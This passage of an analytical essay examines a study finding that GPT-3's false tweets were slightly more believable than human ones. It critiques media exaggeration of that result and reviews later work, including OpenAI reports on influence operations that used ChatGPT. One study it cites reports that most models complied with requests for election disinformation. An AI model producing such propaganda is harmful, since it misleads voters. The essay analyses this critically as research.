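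The authors propose "resignation theory" to explain the fall. In this theory, when people face a lot of information whose source or purpose is hard to determine, they become discouraged, stop evaluating it critically, and rely on simple cues such as the emotions it evokes. This would be worrying if true, because even accurate machine-written text would then help disinformation.

The quiz offers little support for the idea that participants stopped trying to evaluate what they read. Eleven tweets are not a large amount of information, and a person can lose confidence without giving up. Participants did no better than guessing at recognising AI text, so those who came to find it very difficult had judged their ability correctly. The authors mention this possibility when they suggest that participants realised there was no clear marker of machine writing. Participants also grew more confident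 about recognising disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with their having given up.

Spitale and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is that the quiz made participants more aware of what GPT-3 can do, and so more sceptical of all the tweets. The other is the Dunning-Kruger effect, which usually refers to the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their ability. The authors apply it more loosely, to people who lose motivation when they discover that they are worse at something than they thought. They prefer resignation theory because some researchers regard the Dunning-Kruger effect as a statistical artefact, but doubts about that effect are not evidence for resignation. Participants were also hardly overconfident, as their initial average of 2.69 was already on the difficult side of the scale's midpoint.

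The existing data might allow a better test. Because the topics came in random order, later tweets were no harder on average than earlier ones. If participants gave up, they should have answered faster towards the end and become worse at telling true tweets from false ones. Practice would also make them faster, but it should not make them less accurate.

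## How journalists and researchers responded

Journalists covered the study on the day it came out, 28 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. They mostly got the direction of the results right, but few of them mentioned how small the gap was between GPT-3's false tweets and the human-written ones. Calma's article for The Verge, *AI-generated tweets might be more convincing than real people, research finds*, did mention it, describing GPT-3's false tweets as "slightly more effective" at deceiving participants. Calma also points out that participants could not look at the profile behind a tweet.

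Spitale was more alarming in his remarks to Calma, saying that such models "could easily be weaponized to generate storms of disinformation", though he also called himself a big fan of the technology. The University of Zurich's press release included a heading about large-scale disinformation campaigns. The experiment tested single tweets, so it provided little evidence about campaigns, but reporters who wrote about floods of AI propaganda were echoing the researchers and their university.

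MIT Technology Review reported that people were 3% less likely to spot a false tweet if AI had written it. Spitale told the magazine that he expected a bigger gap with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Jon Roozenbeek, who studies misinformation at the University of Cambridge, said in the same article that it was too early to panic.

### What "3% less likely" means

Participants spotted 92% of the false tweets from Twitter users and 89% of those from GPT-3. The difference is 3 percentage points, but "3% less likely" is also correct as a relative figure, because 89 is about 97% of 92.

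Participants believed 8% of the false tweets written by Twitter users and 11% of those written by GPT-3. From the same answers, a reporter could accurately have written that people were about 38% more likely to believe GPT-3's false tweets or that they were 3% less likely to recognize them as false, but the two figures would have given readers very different impressions.

The 38% is also much less certain than it looks, because the published percentages are rounded. The 8% could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, and the 11% could be 10.5% to 11.5%, so the relative increase could be between 24% and 53%. It would have been clearer than either version to say "three more believers in every hundred readers".

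### Headlines that went further than the data

The least accurate headline was Tech.co's *ChatGPT Makes Spotting Fake News Impossible for Most People*. Participants spotted 89% of GPT-3's false tweets, when guessing would have given them 50%. They couldn't tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, and the headline seems to confuse the two tasks. The study also didn't use ChatGPT. Tech.co also argues that education is not always a sufficient defence, since most participants had a degree, but the participants caught about nine in ten false tweets.

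TheWrap's *OpenAI’s GPT-3 Is Better Than Humans at Creating, Tweeting Fake News* describes the results accurately, but its headline wrongly suggests that GPT-3 tweeted. The researchers showed its text to survey participants as images, so they didn't learn how far it would have spread on Twitter.

Even Calma's careful article contains a small mistake. It says one limitation of the study is that Twitter users might have written their tweets with help from "apps like ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out after the researchers had collected the tweets.

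Germani, a co-author of the study, mistakenly told Dolan that AI-written information was often more likely than human-written text to be taken for human writing. The published averages for the two sources are equal. Fox News repeated the remark and opened its own article with the claim, attributing it to the study.

Neither article gives those figures, and a reporter could easily have missed the problem even with the paper at hand. Spitale and colleagues report the share of correct answers, which was 0.63 for tweets by people and 0.37 for tweets by GPT-3, and at a glance the difference looks large. A reader has to subtract 0.37 from 1 to find that participants took GPT-3's tweets for human writing 63% of the time, as often as they did tweets by people.

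### How other researchers used the paper

Researchers have simplified the result too. In a 2025 study, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Angus Williams and colleagues, mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, quote the scores of 0.92 and 0.89 and take them to imply that GPT-3 was better than humans at misinforming people. Spitale and his colleagues drew the same conclusion but called the effect small. Williams and colleagues mention neither this nor the larger gap between GPT-3's true tweets and human-written ones, which suggests a possible benefit of the technology.

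Their literature review shows that the evidence is mixed. It describes a study by Kreps and colleagues in which readers found AI-written news at least as credible as human-written articles, and one by Zellers and colleagues in which readers trusted AI-written articles more than human-written disinformation. But participants in a study by Bashardoust and colleagues rated AI-generated fake news as less accurate than human-written fake news, the opposite of Spitale's result.

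These results needn't contradict each other, because each team chose its own model, instructions and human texts. An AI-written story may well be more believable than a random tweet but less believable than a false story that has already fooled many people. Tweets from a different set of users might even have reversed the small gap Spitale found between GPT-3's false tweets and human-written ones.

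Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They don't mention Spitale's study, which had been out for months, but they make a much fuller case for Roozenbeek's side.

They mainly argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active people, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, accounts for most of the consumption. More false stories won't give anyone more time to read them. Reaching people is the expensive part of a campaign, and cheaper writing does little to reduce that cost.

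Simon and colleagues also doubt that better writing would help propagandists much. Propagandists can already do a lot to make a false story look more reliable, and sometimes choose not to because polished text may seem less authentic. Reliable publishers can use AI too. Since people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

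In Spitale's study, participants were about 38% more likely to believe a false tweet if GPT-3 had written it, and about 17% more likely to believe a true one. By this rough comparison, the increase was a little over twice as large for false tweets, far below the estimated 20 times.

This comparison assumes that honest publishers and propagandists use AI equally, which is doubtful. A health agency has to check what it publishes and may be slow to adopt a new tool, while a propagandist has little reason to wait. An argument about the average user is also less reassuring if a small group of heavy consumers can do serious harm, for instance by refusing vaccines during an outbreak. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects might be worse elsewhere.

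### Do more capable models widen the gap?

A direct test of Spitale's prediction about GPT-4 would repeat the quiz with tweets from a newer model. The earlier, less direct experiments that Williams and colleagues review suggest that more capable models bring modest gains. Kreps and colleagues compared news articles from three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The largest model was about four times the size of the smallest, but the average credibility of its best articles was only slightly higher, at 6.93 against 6.65. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasive messages from 24 models and found that larger models had only a marginal advantage, which came mainly from writing more coherently and staying on topic.

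If that explanation also holds for false tweets, a newer model would improve most on GPT-3's clumsy ones, such as the tweet claiming the earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way. It would improve less on tweets that were already clear and plausible. The gap could still widen, since a few weak tweets pull down the average for all 55.

Williams and colleagues tested whether people could recognise writing by 13 models. They ran three experiments, each with 780 British participants. Two used an invented accusation that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds, written from a left-wing or a right-wing perspective. The third used a false announcement that the date of local elections in London had changed.

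Each participant saw a mix of 120 texts, with 15 by one model and 15 by people for each of the four stages of an imagined campaign: the opening of a news article, biographies for fake accounts, posts about the news, and replies. Each experiment had about 60 participants per model. The human writers, another research team, worked from the same prompts as the models. This removes a weakness of Spitale's study, in which GPT-3 had instructions and the Twitter users had none.

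Participants mistook text from nine of the 13 models for human writing more than half the time. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had the highest averages, at 62% and 59%, and participants judged their text to be human more often than text written by people. Germani's claim, though wrong about GPT-3's tweets, is therefore true of these two models. The models did worst on the London election, where a convincing text needs local knowledge.

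Comparing a model with human writers is more informative than checking whether it passes a 50% mark. In Spitale's quiz, GPT-3's tweets passed as human 63% of the time, more often than Llama 3's texts did in the study by Williams and colleagues, which uses the 50% mark, but so did the tweets by people. A model that scored 55% where people scored 80% would pass the 50% test but still be fairly easy to recognise.

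The researchers also sent the 13 models 2,200 requests for election disinformation, without trying to get around refusals. Only three models refused more than 10% of the requests in either of the two scenarios, and those three refused more often when asked to write from a right-wing perspective. The refusals did not work as propaganda, and participants recognized them immediately when they appeared among the texts.

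The experiments did not measure whether anyone believed the false claims, so they can't settle whether Spitale was right to predict a wider gap. They do make it likely that GPT-3's success at passing for a person did not depend on the particular 110 synthetic tweets he used. The newest model tested dates from April 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

### Believing, being persuaded and acting

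Judging a tweet accurate also doesn't show that it changed the reader's mind. A participant who already thought that vaccines cause autism could have judged a tweet containing that claim to be accurate without being influenced by it. To measure persuasion, researchers have to compare people's views after reading a text with their views beforehand, or with the views of similar people who didn't read it.

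A Stanford team that included the political scientist Michael Tomz found that GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda with limited human effort. According to Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine*, the experiment probably underestimates the danger because participants read a single passage, whereas real propaganda works by repetition, which AI makes very easy. The team expected GPT-4 to be more persuasive and to need less human help, much as Spitale did. Tomz points out that small effects can decide close elections.

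Another common worry, that AI could make messages more persuasive by tailoring them to individuals, has had less support. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4 data about the people it was writing for, its political messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untailored ones. Simon and colleagues add that political advertising, targeted or not, generally has small effects.

The quiz did not measure whether people would share the tweets or act on them. Someone might share a doubtful story because it is funny or makes an opponent look bad, and not share one they believe. The tweet about drawing a flat Earth could be shared widely on Twitter without convincing anybody. A person can also accept that a vaccine is safe and still not get round to having it.

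### What a real operation looks like

Real propaganda campaigns provide a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and that very likely belonged to people in Russia. Their operators wrote prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English posts, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of their origin. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia.

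Most of the institute's apparent authority came from copied articles and the names of real experts, not from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute also listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. According to the summary above Brandt's article, the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, "complete with papers". This overstates the role of AI, much as some of the 2023 headlines did, since OpenAI found that its models had written neither the articles nor the country reports.

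OpenAI judged that the operation had limited impact. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but typical posts got few views. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category Three means that it appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

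View and follower counts show how many people may have seen a message, but not how many believed it. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, and it has an interest in how the public views them. Still, the case suggests that AI was useful for producing the fluent English the operators needed to avoid giving themselves away. GPT-3 could already write tweets that passed for human writing. The operators also relied on an institution's name and the reputations of real academics, which Spitale and his colleagues had deliberately left out of their quiz.

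Researchers can also search for machine-written posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, planted GPT-written messages among real posts to test detection software, then looked for clusters of suspected AI text by user, time and topic. Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 American presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. These figures depend on how often the software mistakes human writing for AI text, and they don't show whether the posts influenced anyone. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether foreign influence campaigns sway public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

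In October 2026, OpenAI reported on two more operations. The company found that attempts to place false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An Iranian operation published almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented authors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped make the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. Publication in these outlets is better evidence than a view count that the quality of AI writing matters, though at least one of the articles appeared in a section where anyone can post without review.

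The other operation, a Russian one, did affect people's behavior. Its operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to the news by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. The operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.
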